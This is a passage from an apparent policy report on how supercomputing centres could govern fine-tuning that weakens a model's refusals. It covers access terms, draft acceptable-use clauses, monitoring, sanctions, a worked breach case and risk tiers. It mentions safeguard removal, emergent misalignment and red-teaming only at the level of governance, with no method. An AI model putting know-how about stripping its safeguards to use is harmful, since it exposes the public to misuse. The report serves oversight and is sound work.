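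The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's separate *Acceptable Use Policy* lists banned conduct in more detail. Users may not break the law, work outside the scope of their award, try to identify people in anonymised data (with a narrow exception) or bring the university into disrepute. They need the director's approval to mine cryptocurrency, even for research. Neither this policy nor the access terms mention fine-tuning, testing models for safety or releasing weights.

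Under the policy, researchers who need to store terrorist content must first get written permission from a research ethics committee. The university's information security team, the centre's director and the University Secretary's office should then be told of the approval. For obscene or defamatory content, researchers need written permission from the university's chief digital and information officer.

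A group that wanted to train a model to recognise extremist propaganda would have to follow this procedure for its data. But the policy does not require anyone to ask what else the trained model could do, such as write propaganda.

The ethics clause in the machine's funding agreement does not require a review of each user's model. Under the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, the university and UKRI are jointly responsible for taking ethical issues to the relevant approval body, and work that needs approval cannot start without it. The clause applies only to "the Project", which the agreement defines as installing the machine, running it and managing access to it. The definition expressly excludes users' own research, though Bristol and UKRI arguably still have to consider ethical issues in how they manage access.

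Bristol could easily add a rule on fine-tuning. It can change the terms in good faith at any time, for example to adapt to new technology, but it promises advance notice of material changes. Users accept the new terms by continuing to use the machine.

### The EU's rule on trustworthy AI

EuroHPC is unusual in making access depend on the character of the AI being developed. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024), numbered 2024/1732, added Article 16(2a) to EuroHPC's founding regulation. Under this article, only proposals for developing "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values are eligible.

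The article applies to supercomputers designed mainly for AI and to older ones upgraded for it. Read literally, it excludes general-purpose machines that have not been upgraded, although the Estonian and Finnish projects showed how much fine-tuning a team can do on a general-purpose machine.

The amendment defines an AI factory but not trustworthy or ethical AI. This could cause problems for safety researchers, because a team that trains a model to misbehave in order to study it is not literally developing a trustworthy model. A sensible reviewer would consider the team's purpose and admit the project, but the wording doesn't guarantee that. It also offers no guidance on the more common case of a well-intended project whose model might lose some of its refusals.

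EuroHPC applies the rule rather lightly in its calls for proposals. The AI for Science call has "a focus on ethical" AI, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications* (2025) has a similar aim. Both calls use three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. Neither has a separate criterion for ethics or safety, so "ethical" describes the programme more than it sets a requirement for individual proposals.

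EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024), an earlier version of the second call, explains the scoring. It dates from shortly before the amendment but used the same criteria. The host checked that the project was technically feasible, then two independent experts scored the proposal from 0 to 5 on each criterion. A proposal needed at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total. The second criterion covered a project's "potential impacts", so an expert could have marked down a dangerous project, but the call contained no instruction to look for danger.

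The whole process was meant to take about a month. A successful applicant for LUMI received 35,000 node-hours. The Estonian team counted eight GPUs per node, which makes this 280,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times what the team needed for all its experiments.

Some projects get even less scrutiny from EuroHPC. According to EuroHPC JU's slides *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), applications to AI for Science from EU-funded research projects pass "without further evaluation" and have priority. The EU will have reviewed these projects when it funded them, but that may have been long before the team chose a base model.

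Companies have a separate track with two quick routes, Playground and Fast Lane. EuroHPC JU assesses these applications on a rolling, first-come, first-served basis, while a panel of experts evaluates requests for larger amounts of computing. Fast Lane is for users who need a medium amount of GPU time, which is probably more than enough to remove a strong model's safeguards.

The 2024 amendment lists testing and evaluating general-purpose models among the main uses of AI-optimised machines, and support for that work among the services of an AI factory. So a host that offered to run safety tests on its users' models would be doing part of the job the EU gave it.

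Regulation 2026/150, which provided for gigafactories, kept Article 16(2a) but replaced Article 16(1), which covers the use of EuroHPC supercomputers in general. The 2021 text of Article 16(1) on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, required a focus on "civilian applications". The new version from the Council of the European Union omits those words.

### Military use and export control

Even before the omission, the 2021 regulation allowed the EU to request direct access for cases it considers essential to its security and defence. Individual hosts can still set stricter rules, so the omission does not open every EuroHPC machine to arms manufacturers. HPC Vega requires an "exclusive focus on civil applications", and Discoverer prohibits military and weapons-related work. Applicants to the 2024 AI call also had to promise not to use their results for military purposes. But a host that has relied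 on the founding regulation to keep its machine civilian should now add the restriction to its own access terms.

A ban on military work gives limited protection against dangerous models because it depends on the project's purpose. A group that tunes a model to find flaws in hospital software is doing civilian work, but the model may be as useful to an attacker as one built for an army.

Export-control law restricts the transfer abroad of certain goods, software and technical knowledge with military uses. A transfer can be electronic, so giving an account to a colleague in another country may count as one. Hosts mostly leave users to work out how the law applies to them. Isambard-AI users are "wholly responsible" for complying with British and American export controls, both for their project's output and for anyone who gets access to the machine. Bristol warns them to take particular care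 when connecting from outside the UK. ACCESS tells users to work with their local government, their institution and the organisation that runs the machine to find out which rules apply.

The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich requires a more specific promise if a project member is a citizen of a country under an arms embargo. Under its agreement for project leaders (LRZ, 2022), the leader must affirm that the results are not associated with military use as described in EU export law. The agreement does not limit the constitutional freedom of basic research whose results are generally accessible, and it describes basic research as work not primarily aimed at a specific practical goal. A study of why fine-tuning weakens refusals might qualify, but a project to build a medical assistant probably would not.

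The citizenship of the people who train a model reveals little about what the model can do. If they publish the weights, people in an embargoed country can download them regardless of who trained the model. Export rules commonly exempt information that is already public, so they are unlikely to stop anyone from obtaining an open-weight model. They could still apply to a tuned model that contained controlled technical knowledge, but a typical language or medical project is unlikely to produce one.

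### Monitoring and sanctions

Hosts keep many records, mostly about people and computing time. ACCESS logs activity for accounting, monitoring and security, and users must re-accept its policy every 12 months. Project leaders must vet everyone they add and can suspend a member's access. Giving leaders this responsibility is sensible for fine-tuning, because they are much more likely than the host to know what the team is training its model to do. It fails if the leader is the one acting unsafely, or hasn't thought about safety either.

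EuroHPC relies heavily on a final report. Under the 2024 call, the project leader had to submit it within three months of the end of the project, and a missing report could disqualify every member of the research group from future applications. The report covers the project's results and the team's experience of the machine, and the project leader may submit it after the team has put its weights online.

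The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing deals with minor breaches itself and may inform the project leader or the funder. Users can expect to be suspended during the investigation of serious or repeated breaches, and may lose access permanently. Bristol reports crimes to the police "where appropriate", while ACCESS promises to report any illegal activity to the authorities. For most academics, losing access is probably the more realistic threat, and a group that depends on free computing could lose a year's work as a result.

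The only rule specifically about AI in ACCESS's policy bans uploading allocation proposals to unapproved generative AI tools. It does not apply to the models that users train.

### How the rules apply to unsafe fine-tuning

The table applies Isambard-AI's terms to the main ways in which fine-tuning can make a model less safe.

| What the team does | Rule most likely to apply |
|---|---|
| Removes refusals in order to commit a crime | Ban on illegal purposes; use outside the approved project |
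| Removes refusals for approved safety research | None, since AI safety research is one of the machine's purposes |
| Weakens refusals by accident while training on harmless data | None |
| Causes emergent misalignment in a legitimate project | None |
| Adds hacking or virology skills in an approved project | Possibly export control, or the power to close accounts that pose a security risk to others |

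The rules address deliberate crime much better than accidents. A team whose fine-tuning accidentally makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests breaks no rule and has no duty to check for this change.

Users also promise not to use the machine for "immoral purposes". A host would be wrong to stretch this phrase to cover a careless project. Bristol's examples include theft, terrorism and cruelty, and tuning a medical model without testing its refusals is nothing like these. Applying such a vague ban to ordinary research would also confirm the fears of people who worry about academic freedom.

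The base model's licence may add restrictions. Bristol's acceptable-use policy forbids users from breaching software licences, and ACCESS requires users to follow the terms of third-party applications. If a model's licence prohibited removing safeguards, a user who removed them might also break the cluster's rules. This depends on whether model weights count as software, and it would not cover the many open-weight models whose licences have no such restriction.

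### The duty to publish

A host's own terms may require a team to share a tuned model even if the host is worried about it. Isambard-AI's users promise to share "the useful results" of their research with the public and with others who could benefit. A broader clause on subsidies requires them to make all results freely available "for wider societal benefit". ACCESS awards time for open research meant for publication, and guidance for the NAIRR pilot requires research products to be openly available. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* describes open science as work whose results are available for open access.

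These duties are justified because the public paid for the computing, other scientists need to check the results, and a company should not get free supercomputer time to develop a private product. For the great majority of projects, including the Estonian one, sharing the model does no harm and is much of their purpose. Sharing conflicts with safety only when the weights themselves are dangerous.

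None of these clauses mentions weights. Article 17(7) of EuroHPC's founding regulation, for example, requires most users to take an open-science approach to sharing "knowledge gained" on the machines. A team that published its methods and findings but withheld the weights would have a good argument that it had shared the knowledge. The argument is weaker under a duty to share "all results" or "research products", since a tuned model may be the project's main product.

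Applicants to EuroHPC's 2024 call had to let EuroHPC publish their final reports. A report could describe how a team removed a model's safeguards, and in some safety research a detailed account of the method could be as hazardous as the model.

The terms contain some exceptions, but not for safety reasons. Article 17(7) exempts small and medium-sized companies working on private innovation, so a start-up may keep its model secret even if the model is harmless. Universities have no equivalent exemption for dangerous models.

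Universities can make a better argument for withholding model weights from the rules of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, because Article 17(7) refers to that programme's rules on open science. Those rules call for research data to be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". A team could reasonably argue that secrecy is necessary for a model that would help someone make a biological weapon. But the principle was written for data and may not cover model weights.

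Elsewhere, teams would have to rely on softer wording. Bristol asks for "every reasonable effort" to use results for the machine's stated purposes, and a dangerous model is hard to describe as useful or beneficial to society. Bristol also allows some officially sensitive work if users protect it properly, so it cannot expect them to publish everything. ACCESS tells users to respect confidentiality agreements. LUMI says only that results "should" be public.

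These exceptions would probably protect a team that withheld a dangerous model with the host's support. They are less useful to a host that wants to withhold a model against the team's wishes, because the team could cite the host's own terms to argue for release. The host may also be unable to change those terms alone. The University of Bristol's funding agreement makes both Bristol and UKRI responsible for ensuring that users disseminate their useful results, so Bristol would need UKRI's consent to weaken that duty.

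The EU has added a stronger duty for some of the largest projects. Under Article 12b(11), which the Council of the European Union added in January 2026, the EU can give free computing time on AI factories and gigafactories to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". These models must be "widely available" to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. A developer might satisfy this by giving the weights only to approved European organisations, which would be safer than putting them online for everyone. But the article has no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Article 16(2a) would not fix this, because it covers which proposals get computing time and has no rule for the finished model.

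## Writing and enforcing the acceptable-use policy

Existing access terms contain little about careless or accidental changes to a model, but a host can close most of that gap by adding a page or two to its acceptable-use policy. The indented passages are draft wording that a host's lawyers would need to adapt to its contracts.

### Which activities to cover

A policy that covers only "fine-tuning" leaves out other ways of changing a model. Some researchers treat continued pretraining as a separate activity. Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, much as the Estonian team did when it added a chat vector. It may need no training. The policy should also cover distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers.

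A host can avoid listing every fine-tuning method by covering any work that produces new weights. That would include projects such as a camera system that spots sick dairy cows, for which questions about refusals are irrelevant. Limiting the rules to language models and models of biology or chemistry would exempt most such projects. It could also miss a new kind of hazardous model, so the host should be able to extend the rules to other models at short notice.

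> These rules apply to any work that creates or changes the weights of a language model, or of a model of biological sequences or chemicals. Such work includes fine-tuning, continued pretraining, merging models and training one model on another's output. These rules also apply if you use the cluster to produce training data for such work elsewhere.

Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, covers fine-tuning in its cluster guidelines. Staff may fine-tune open models if the weights, code and tools stay on internal storage and the job has no outbound network access. They should request an AI review before using protected data. These are good rules for keeping patient data private, but they do not address what the tuned model can do. The guidelines also ban all DeepSeek models over surveillance and security concerns. This is a blunt rule for weights running on a machine with no outside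 connection, and it excludes one of the five leading open models even from harmless projects.

### What teams must declare

The host needs to know the base model, the subject and source of the data, the intended change and the planned release. Researchers routinely publish some of this anyway, so a one-page form asking for it would add little work. For example, *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), a machine-learning paper, names its base models and their licence in its appendix and reports that each main run took about 19 hours on four H100s.

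The most informative answer in a declaration is the intended change to the model, since "better Estonian" and "better at finding software flaws" call for different follow-up questions. A declaration can fail because its answers are vague or because the team's plans change. Hosts only need to ask for an update when an answer is no longer true, because requiring a new form for every run would create too much paperwork for most teams.

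> Before training starts, the project leader must tell us which model the project will start from, what its data are about and where they come from, what the model should do differently after training, who will receive the weights, and roughly how many tokens and GPU-hours the training will use. If an answer changes substantially, the project leader must tell us before the project continues. The project does not need to report individual experiments.

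### What to ban outright

A host can ban fine-tuning by subject or by purpose. Subjects are easier to check, but banning them can stop valuable work. For example, the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) of CLIMB, a British computing service for microbiologists, lists pathogen genomics among its main permitted activities. A ban on training models with pathogen data would shut out the microbiologists CLIMB is meant to serve.

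A ban on harmful purposes avoids this problem, but the host may be unable to prove what someone intended. The ban should therefore be short and leave risky work with a legitimate purpose to the approval process. It should also cover lying to the host, which is often easier to prove than a plan to cause harm.

> You may not create or change a model in order to help anyone injure people, make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, break into computers without permission, or sexually exploit children. You may not knowingly give us false information about a model or its training.

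### Why "no removal of safeguards" is a bad clause

The rule "Users must not remove a model's safeguards" could block safety research and miss dangerous training. It would stop a university team from stripping the refusals from an 8-billion-parameter model to test whether a new defence can prevent this, even if the team planned to delete the result. A second team could break the rule by accident if it trained the same model on harmless Welsh text and did not notice that the model now answers more dangerous requests. The rule would not apply to a third team that teaches advanced virology to a model that never had safety training.

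The rule stops only the first team, whose work could make other models safer. The Welsh team has not removed any safeguards on purpose, and the virology team had none to remove. TamperBench, the comparison of 21 models described earlier, would also have broken the rule.

A stricter rule could require every tuned model to refuse harmful requests as reliably as its base model. That would cover the Welsh team's accident, but it would also make a common side effect misconduct and give teams a reason not to look for it. It would also prevent security teams from tuning a model to discuss real attacks, which Hugging Face's staff needed a model to do during the July 2026 break-in.

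A better clause treats deliberate weakening, accidental weakening and new hazardous skills separately:

> You need our approval before you deliberately make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. We approve this for safety research, defensive security and other work with a good reason. You also need our approval before you train a model, whether or not it has safeguards, to be better at tasks that could materially help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. Ordinary training can weaken safeguards by accident, which is not misconduct, but you must check for it before anyone outside your project receives the model and tell us if you find a serious change.

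"Serious" and "materially" leave room for disagreement, so the host should publish examples and say which tests it accepts.

### The approval route

Bristol's procedure for terrorist material, which requires an ethics committee's written permission, is a useful example. CLIMB has a broader rule that allows research on sensitive material if the institution's ethics and governance committees approve it in consultation with CLIMB's managers. CLIMB says its policy is not intended to limit academic freedom.

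An ethics committee knows how to protect patients and volunteers, but it may never have considered how someone could misuse model weights. The host could instead appoint two reviewers, one from its own staff and one independent AI safety researcher, and involve the ethics committee when the data or participants require it. The approval should cover a line of research rather than each run, since a study of defences may need hundreds of runs.

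> Send us a short plan that explains what you want to learn, why a less capable model would not be enough, who will have access to the weights, when you will delete them and what you will publish. Two reviewers will answer within ten working days and give reasons for any refusal. Approval covers related experiments for up to a year.

The team testing a defence might promise to limit access to four named people, keep the weights on the cluster, and delete them once its paper is accepted. It could still publish its results and the code for the defence. Reviewers should approve a plan like this quickly. The virology team would need to explain much more, especially if it started with one of the strongest open models.

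### The base model's licence

Open-weight licences differ widely in the uses they allow. Apache 2.0, which covers the Qwen3 models in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, does not restrict what people use a model for. Other models come with lists of forbidden uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites the policies for Meta's Llama 4 and Google's Gemma, along with a legal article that calls such restrictions a "mirage". Developers may struggle to enforce them, partly because it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. A host can enforce them more easily because it can make compliance with the licence a condition of its own contract.

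Licences can also conflict with a cluster's rules. The University of Bristol's access terms require users to make all results freely available and to guarantee that the conditions attached to software they install do not conflict with the terms. A team whose base model has limits on sharing could therefore be in breach before training starts. In distillation, the terms of the model that generates the training examples also apply, and some companies restrict what customers may do with their models' output.

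> Follow the licences of your base model, your datasets and any model whose output you train on. For this purpose, model weights count as software. If a licence conflicts with your duty to share results, tell us before you start.

### Who answers for students and collaborators

A doctoral student may run the training while a professor leads the project and the contract binds the university. CLIMB requires the professor to "take full responsibility" for students, postdoctoral researchers and foreign collaborators, and to remove their access when they leave. Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre has a similar rule in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2022). Jisc, which runs the network connecting British universities, makes each connected organisation responsible for its users.

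Bristol allows sub-accounts only for employees of organisations named on the grant. A strict reading of this rule excludes doctoral students who receive a stipend but have no employment contract. A host that wants students to follow its rules should say plainly that students can have accounts.

Putting one person in charge gives the host someone to call. But the leader of a large group cannot know about every run, and a leader who expects to be punished for a student's mistake has a reason to conceal it. The policy can divide the responsibility:

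> The project leader is responsible for the declaration, for making sure members know these rules and for removing people who leave. Members are responsible for what they do deliberately. The institution is responsible for any costs under its contract with us. Anyone who leaves must delete their copies of unreleased weights unless the leader and the host agree otherwise.

### Checking who users are

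Banks have to verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering, a practice called "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies selling large amounts of computing power make similar checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter rules, under which providers would log all use against verified identities, refuse unverified users above a compute threshold and let regulators see their records.

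Research hosts already do much of this. Bristol's users log in through an approved institution, normally their university, which vouches for their identity. Cambridge University's cluster keeps each user's affiliation, projects, login history and job records, according to the Research Computing Service's *SRCPS Privacy Policy*. The table compares Egan and Heim's main checks with what a host needs.

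| Proposed check | What a research host often has | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth and official identity number | A login verified by the home institution | A yearly check that the affiliation is current |
| Directors and owners of the organisation | The name of the university or company | Ownership checks for companies, especially new ones |
| Nationality and home address | Sometimes nationality | Only what sanctions or export law requires |
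| Purpose of the computing | A project description | The model declaration |
| Changes in use over time | Job records | A comparison with the declaration |

Egan and Heim proposed setting their scheme's threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of projects reached in 2023. They acknowledged that this would miss less advanced models that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons, and warned that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Identity checks can therefore help keep out impostors and people under sanctions, but they cannot show whether a model is safe, even if the user is a well-known professor.

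Export law may require further restrictions. NSCC requires explicit approval before admitting anyone from an organisation on a US list of unverified parties. In November 2026, the US export-control agency, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Since 2009, the agency had held that selling remote computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries.

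The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, or 14% of Isambard-AI. An academic project with a few Chinese co-authors is unlikely to approach the limit, but a host with large industrial users should find out who owns those companies. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

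### Keeping sensitive weights on the cluster

The same rule formally removed a US export category for AI model weights. Hosts therefore have even less reason to expect export law to keep a dangerous fine-tuned model in one place, so they should write their own rules on storage and copying.

These rules need to cover adapters and checkpoints as well as the finished model. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training, and each one is usable. For most projects, ordinary file permissions are enough. For sensitive weights, the host can require a separate directory, access limited to named users, and a ban on outbound connections like Fred Hutch's. The team then has to bring in its data and software beforehand, which is inconvenient but manageable.

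Bristol also restricts the locations its users may send data to or receive it from. Users must have listed each location in a due diligence assessment, and Bristol or UKRI must have approved it. Bristol could use this rule to decide where sensitive weights may go.

Default deletion schedules may be too slow for hazardous models. NSCC's *Data Management and Retention Policy* (2022) keeps a finished project's data for 30 days and then archives it for five months, unless the users delete it first. Bristol's promise to delete personal data within 60 days does not cover weights. A team with a hazardous model should delete it by an agreed date and confirm the deletion in writing.

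Some weights should not be on a shared cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of commercial computing providers, says that good standard security can stop opportunistic attackers but not well-resourced experts. A university machine with thousands of users is unlikely to do better. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the host should ask the team to move the work to a secure government facility.

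> Keep sensitive weights, including adapters and checkpoints, in the storage we assign. Only people named in your approval may have access. Do not copy the weights elsewhere without our written agreement. Delete them by the agreed date and confirm that you have done so.

### What job records can reveal

Hosts record how many GPUs a job used and for how long, and many also measure how busy the GPUs were. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using such records to audit commercial customers, with the formula given earlier for converting GPU-hours to FLOP. A host can use the same formula to check a project's GPU use against what the project declared. For example, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 48 billion tokens should take about 3,200 H100 GPU-hours at 20% utilisation. The Estonian project used about four times as much compute in total as its two main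 runs did, so a project total of 13,000 GPU-hours would be unremarkable, but 60,000 would be reason to ask for an explanation.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to warn providers when a customer reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. The host of a cluster could similarly send a project leader an automatic message when the project passes twice its estimate, asking whether the plan has changed.

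Records contain much less information about the content of the work. In *OmniPilot* (2026), researchers at Harvard examined the records of 500,000 jobs on a university cluster and could identify only 903, or about 0.2%, that appeared to use vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The records showed how jobs had used the GPUs, but not which model had run. To protect privacy, the researchers chose not to read users' job scripts.

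Software that classifies jobs by their hardware use helps only a little with enforcement. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites software that used hardware measurements to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. If a cluster ran 100,000 jobs a year, software with that accuracy would mislabel 5,000 of them. Even a correct label would identify only the kind of model, not what it was learning.

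### Spot checks and privacy

The host can learn what a model is being taught only by asking the team or looking at its files, and asking is usually better. In a spot check, the host could request the list of datasets, a random sample of documents and the latest test results, then compare them with the declaration. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests spot checks for less risky activity and continuous monitoring for riskier work. On a research cluster, the host could check a small random share of ordinary projects and every project that needed special approval.

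The sample has to be large enough to catch hazardous documents. If 2% of documents are hazardous, a reviewer who reads 20 at random has a 33% chance of finding at least one hazardous document. Reading 100 raises the chance to 87%.

Clusters differ greatly in how freely they let staff read users' files. NSCC promises not to read them without consent, but its chief executive can authorise an exception if it suspects misuse. NSCC tells the user and their employer if it needs the data as evidence. Cirrus, a British service, reserves the right in its *Personal Data and Privacy Policy* to monitor any data stored on its systems to check compliance with its terms. NSCC's approach is better suited to fine-tuning because it allows investigations without requiring researchers with patient records or unpublished results to accept routine inspection.

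Data protection law can further limit what the host may do with users' data. Under the University of Bristol's *Data Processing Terms*, the user's institution controls any personal data, and Bristol may handle them only on that institution's instructions unless the law requires otherwise. Bristol's staff therefore cannot open a medical dataset on their own initiative to see what a model is learning, but they could ask the institution to inspect it or authorise an inspection.

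In the United States, state universities must also consider the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that usage figures have weaker protection than encrypted content, and that whether accepting terms of service counts as consent depends on how clear and specific the terms are. A general right to "monitor use" may not be specific enough to establish consent. Bristol records when each user accepts its terms, in case of a dispute. A host that adds new powers to its terms should ask existing users to accept them again.

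The case for restraint is even stronger for small projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends excluding small-scale computing from controls, partly to protect privacy, but recognises that some specialised models can be dangerous without much compute. A host can address both concerns by asking every team for a short declaration and reading files only when it has a specific reason.

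> We routinely use job records, such as GPU-hours and transfer volumes. We may ask to see your list of datasets, a sample of the data and your test results. We will read your files only if you consent or if the director authorises it in writing because of a specific suspicion. If the director authorises it, we will read only what we need and tell you as soon as we lawfully can.

The University of Bristol keeps general system logs for up to five years, according to its *Data Privacy Policy*, but logs cannot show what a deleted dataset contained. Teams should therefore keep their own list of datasets and training runs for at least as long.

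### Sanctions and appeals

A host needs to be able to stop a dangerous job quickly, without first deciding who was at fault. It can pause the job and outgoing transfers on reasonable suspicion and consider punishment later. Even a pause can make a doctoral student miss a deadline, so the pause should expire unless someone renews it.

CLIMB's sanctions range from a warning to suspension, permanent loss of access and referral to the police. Its managers consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate, how the user responded, any earlier violations and the risk to others. These factors suit fine-tuning because a user could produce the same dangerous model through malice or by choosing a dataset badly. Users can appeal to the managers, then to institutional authorities where appropriate, and serious sanctions can go to independent review. Baskerville can also recover the cost of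 an investigation, but a host should do this only for deliberate breaches, because teams may otherwise be afraid to report mistakes.

> We may pause jobs and transfers at once if we reasonably suspect a serious breach. A pause ends after ten working days unless the director renews it in writing. Before we impose a sanction, we will show you the evidence and hear your explanation. You may appeal to someone outside the cluster's management. We will not punish you for an accidental change to a model if you report it promptly.

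### A breach from discovery to decision

Suppose a team declares that it will teach an 8-billion-parameter model a regional language, using 20 billion tokens of news, books and websites. The job records show about 1,350 GPU-hours, as expected. In a random spot check, the team supplies 100 documents, and the reviewer finds that two are laboratory papers on dangerous pathogens.

The reviewer calls the project leader that day. The host pauses the training and outgoing transfers but leaves the accounts open so the team can collect its records. The leader agrees to an inspection. A member of the host's staff and a biosecurity specialist then examine the dataset list and find a specialized collection of 400 million tokens, which the team added two weeks after training began.

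The leader explains that a hospital wanted a medical assistant in the language, and that a postdoctoral researcher added the collection without checking its contents. Emails from the time support this. But the base model's developer had filtered such material out of the pretraining data, and 400 million tokens is more than the 305 million used in the longest fine-tuning test of filtering described earlier. The specialist tests the model and finds that it has clearly more knowledge of hazardous biology than the base model did. Transfer records show no sign of a copy leaving the cluster.

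The director decides nine working days after the call. The team broke the rule on updating its declaration, and the possible harm was serious. However, the team did not intend harm, cooperated fully and had no earlier breaches. The leader receives a written warning, and the host informs the university and the funder. The team must delete every checkpoint saved after it added the collection, but it can resume from the last one before that and keep two weeks of language training. If it still wants to build the medical assistant, it can submit a new declaration with the hazardous papers removed. The leader has ten working days to appeal.

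If the papers had been a few stray pages in a huge web collection, with no measurable effect on the model, the team would only have needed to remove those pages. If the emails had shown that someone sought out the material to help with an attack, the host should have closed that person's account, secured the weights as evidence and called the police. If someone had already published a copy, the host could only have asked the website to remove it and warned the authorities.

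## Sorting project applications by risk

Once every team has filled in a declaration, the host has to decide which projects need further review. Its ordinary staff need a method they can apply in minutes, because a busy cluster may receive hundreds of applications a year and few of the staff who process them know much about virology or hacking.

### GovAI's compute tiers

In their 2022 comments to the NAIRR task force, Heim and Anderljung proposed sorting projects by how much computing they requested. A team with a small allocation would describe its plans, sign a code of conduct and accept spot checks. A team with a large one would go through an extended review, follow the risk management framework that NIST was then preparing, and agree to policies on how it would publish the model and let others use it.

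Large projects would also have to look for risks in the model itself. The host could require an external audit or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It could also give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for the flaws they find.

Heim and Anderljung chose compute because models trained with more of it tend to perform better, and more capable models have more uses, good and bad. Training data quality also matters, but researchers have no agreed way to measure it. They accepted that compute alone would not be enough. A host could set stricter requirements for fields such as health care, and lower thresholds for fields such as protein folding, where the best models need far less compute than language models do. But they did not want a host to rely on a project's intended use, since someone could use a drug-discovery tool to design toxic substances.

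They left the thresholds open but suggested setting them at a fraction of the compute used to train the best models of the day. If a leading model takes about 10²⁶ operations to train and the fraction is 1%, extended review would begin at 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 700,000 H100 GPU-hours.

### Where sorting by compute works and where it fails

Compute is a good criterion for sorting projects that train a large general-purpose model from scratch. A team cannot easily understate how much it needs, because a job stops when its allocation runs out. A review that takes a few days of staff time costs little compared with a project worth more than $1 million. The number of reviews would also be limited, because all of Isambard-AI's GPU-hours in a year would be enough for only 68 projects of this size.

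Sorting fine-tuning projects by how much compute they need picks out the wrong ones, for the same reason that the legal thresholds do. The Estonian team needed about 45 times as much compute as it reportedly takes to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards.

The host should therefore keep compute as one criterion among several. Toh and Jain propose sorting AI systems into three tiers of access, where a lot of compute can move a system into a stricter tier but a small amount cannot move it into a more lenient one.

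### Four questions

A host can sort most projects with four questions that a team can answer from its declaration. Compute figures are in H100 GPU-hours, and a host should adjust them to the size of its machine.

| Question | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is the base model in hazardous fields? | Well behind the best open models | Somewhat behind them | Among the best in biology, chemistry or hacking, or untested and likely to be strong |
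| What does the project change? | Language, style or a subject far from any hazard | A neighbouring subject, such as medicine or network security | Deliberately worse behaviour, or skills that could materially help an attacker |
| Who will receive the result? | The project team | Approved people, or users of a model that the host runs for them | Anyone |
| How much compute will it use? | Under 100,000 | 100,000 to 500,000 | Over 500,000 |

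The host needs to answer the first question only once per base model. It can keep a list of popular models, rate them from published tests and update the list every few months. Models that others have already tuned need more care. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of the original model does not carry over to its derivatives, which may have lost safeguards or gained skills since the test. If a team starts from another project's medical model, the host should not just copy the original model's rating.

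The second question matters most, because it concerns what the project adds to the world, but it is also the easiest to answer evasively. The subject of the training data is a better clue than the stated aim, at least if the host knows which data are hazardous. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by an academic at the University of Virginia, summarises a proposal in *Science* by Bloomfield and colleagues to label biological datasets from BDL-0 to BDL-4, according to how much they could contribute to worrying AI capabilities. The proposal would restrict a narrow class of new virology data, especially data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. If funders adopted the labels, a host could add a line for them to its form instead of asking its staff to judge virology papers.

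The answer to the third question can change after the project begins, because a team may decide to publish a model it had planned to keep. If the answer changes, the host should sort the project again.

### Combining the answers

Toh and Jain give a system the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates, so a small budget cannot offset a dangerous skill. A stated purpose cannot lower the tier either. But a host that applied this rule to these four questions would review nearly every application, because most academic teams publish their models and would get "high" on the third question.

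A more workable rule has three outcomes. Most projects need only the form and the ordinary tests before release. Some get a short review, in which one staff member talks to the team and can add conditions. A few get a full review by the two reviewers described in the previous section.

A project gets a full review if its change or its compute is rated high. Any other project gets a short review if its compute is rated middle, or if people outside the team will receive the model and either the base model is rated high or the change is rated middle. All remaining projects need only the form. If the team or the host cannot answer a question, the higher of the plausible answers applies.

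Under this rule, an ordinary project can skip the short review if its model stays inside the team, but a hazardous project still needs a full review. Someone could steal or leak the weights, or a team member could misuse them. Restricted access should instead affect the reviewers' decision, since they can approve riskier work if the model will stay on the cluster.

One weakness of the rule is that the host has to interpret the word "materially". The US government's new policy on dangerous biology, discussed below, has a useful test for a similar problem. Under that policy, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". The experts don't have to be confident that the outcome will happen, but one that is technically possible and highly unlikely does not count.

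### Models of biology

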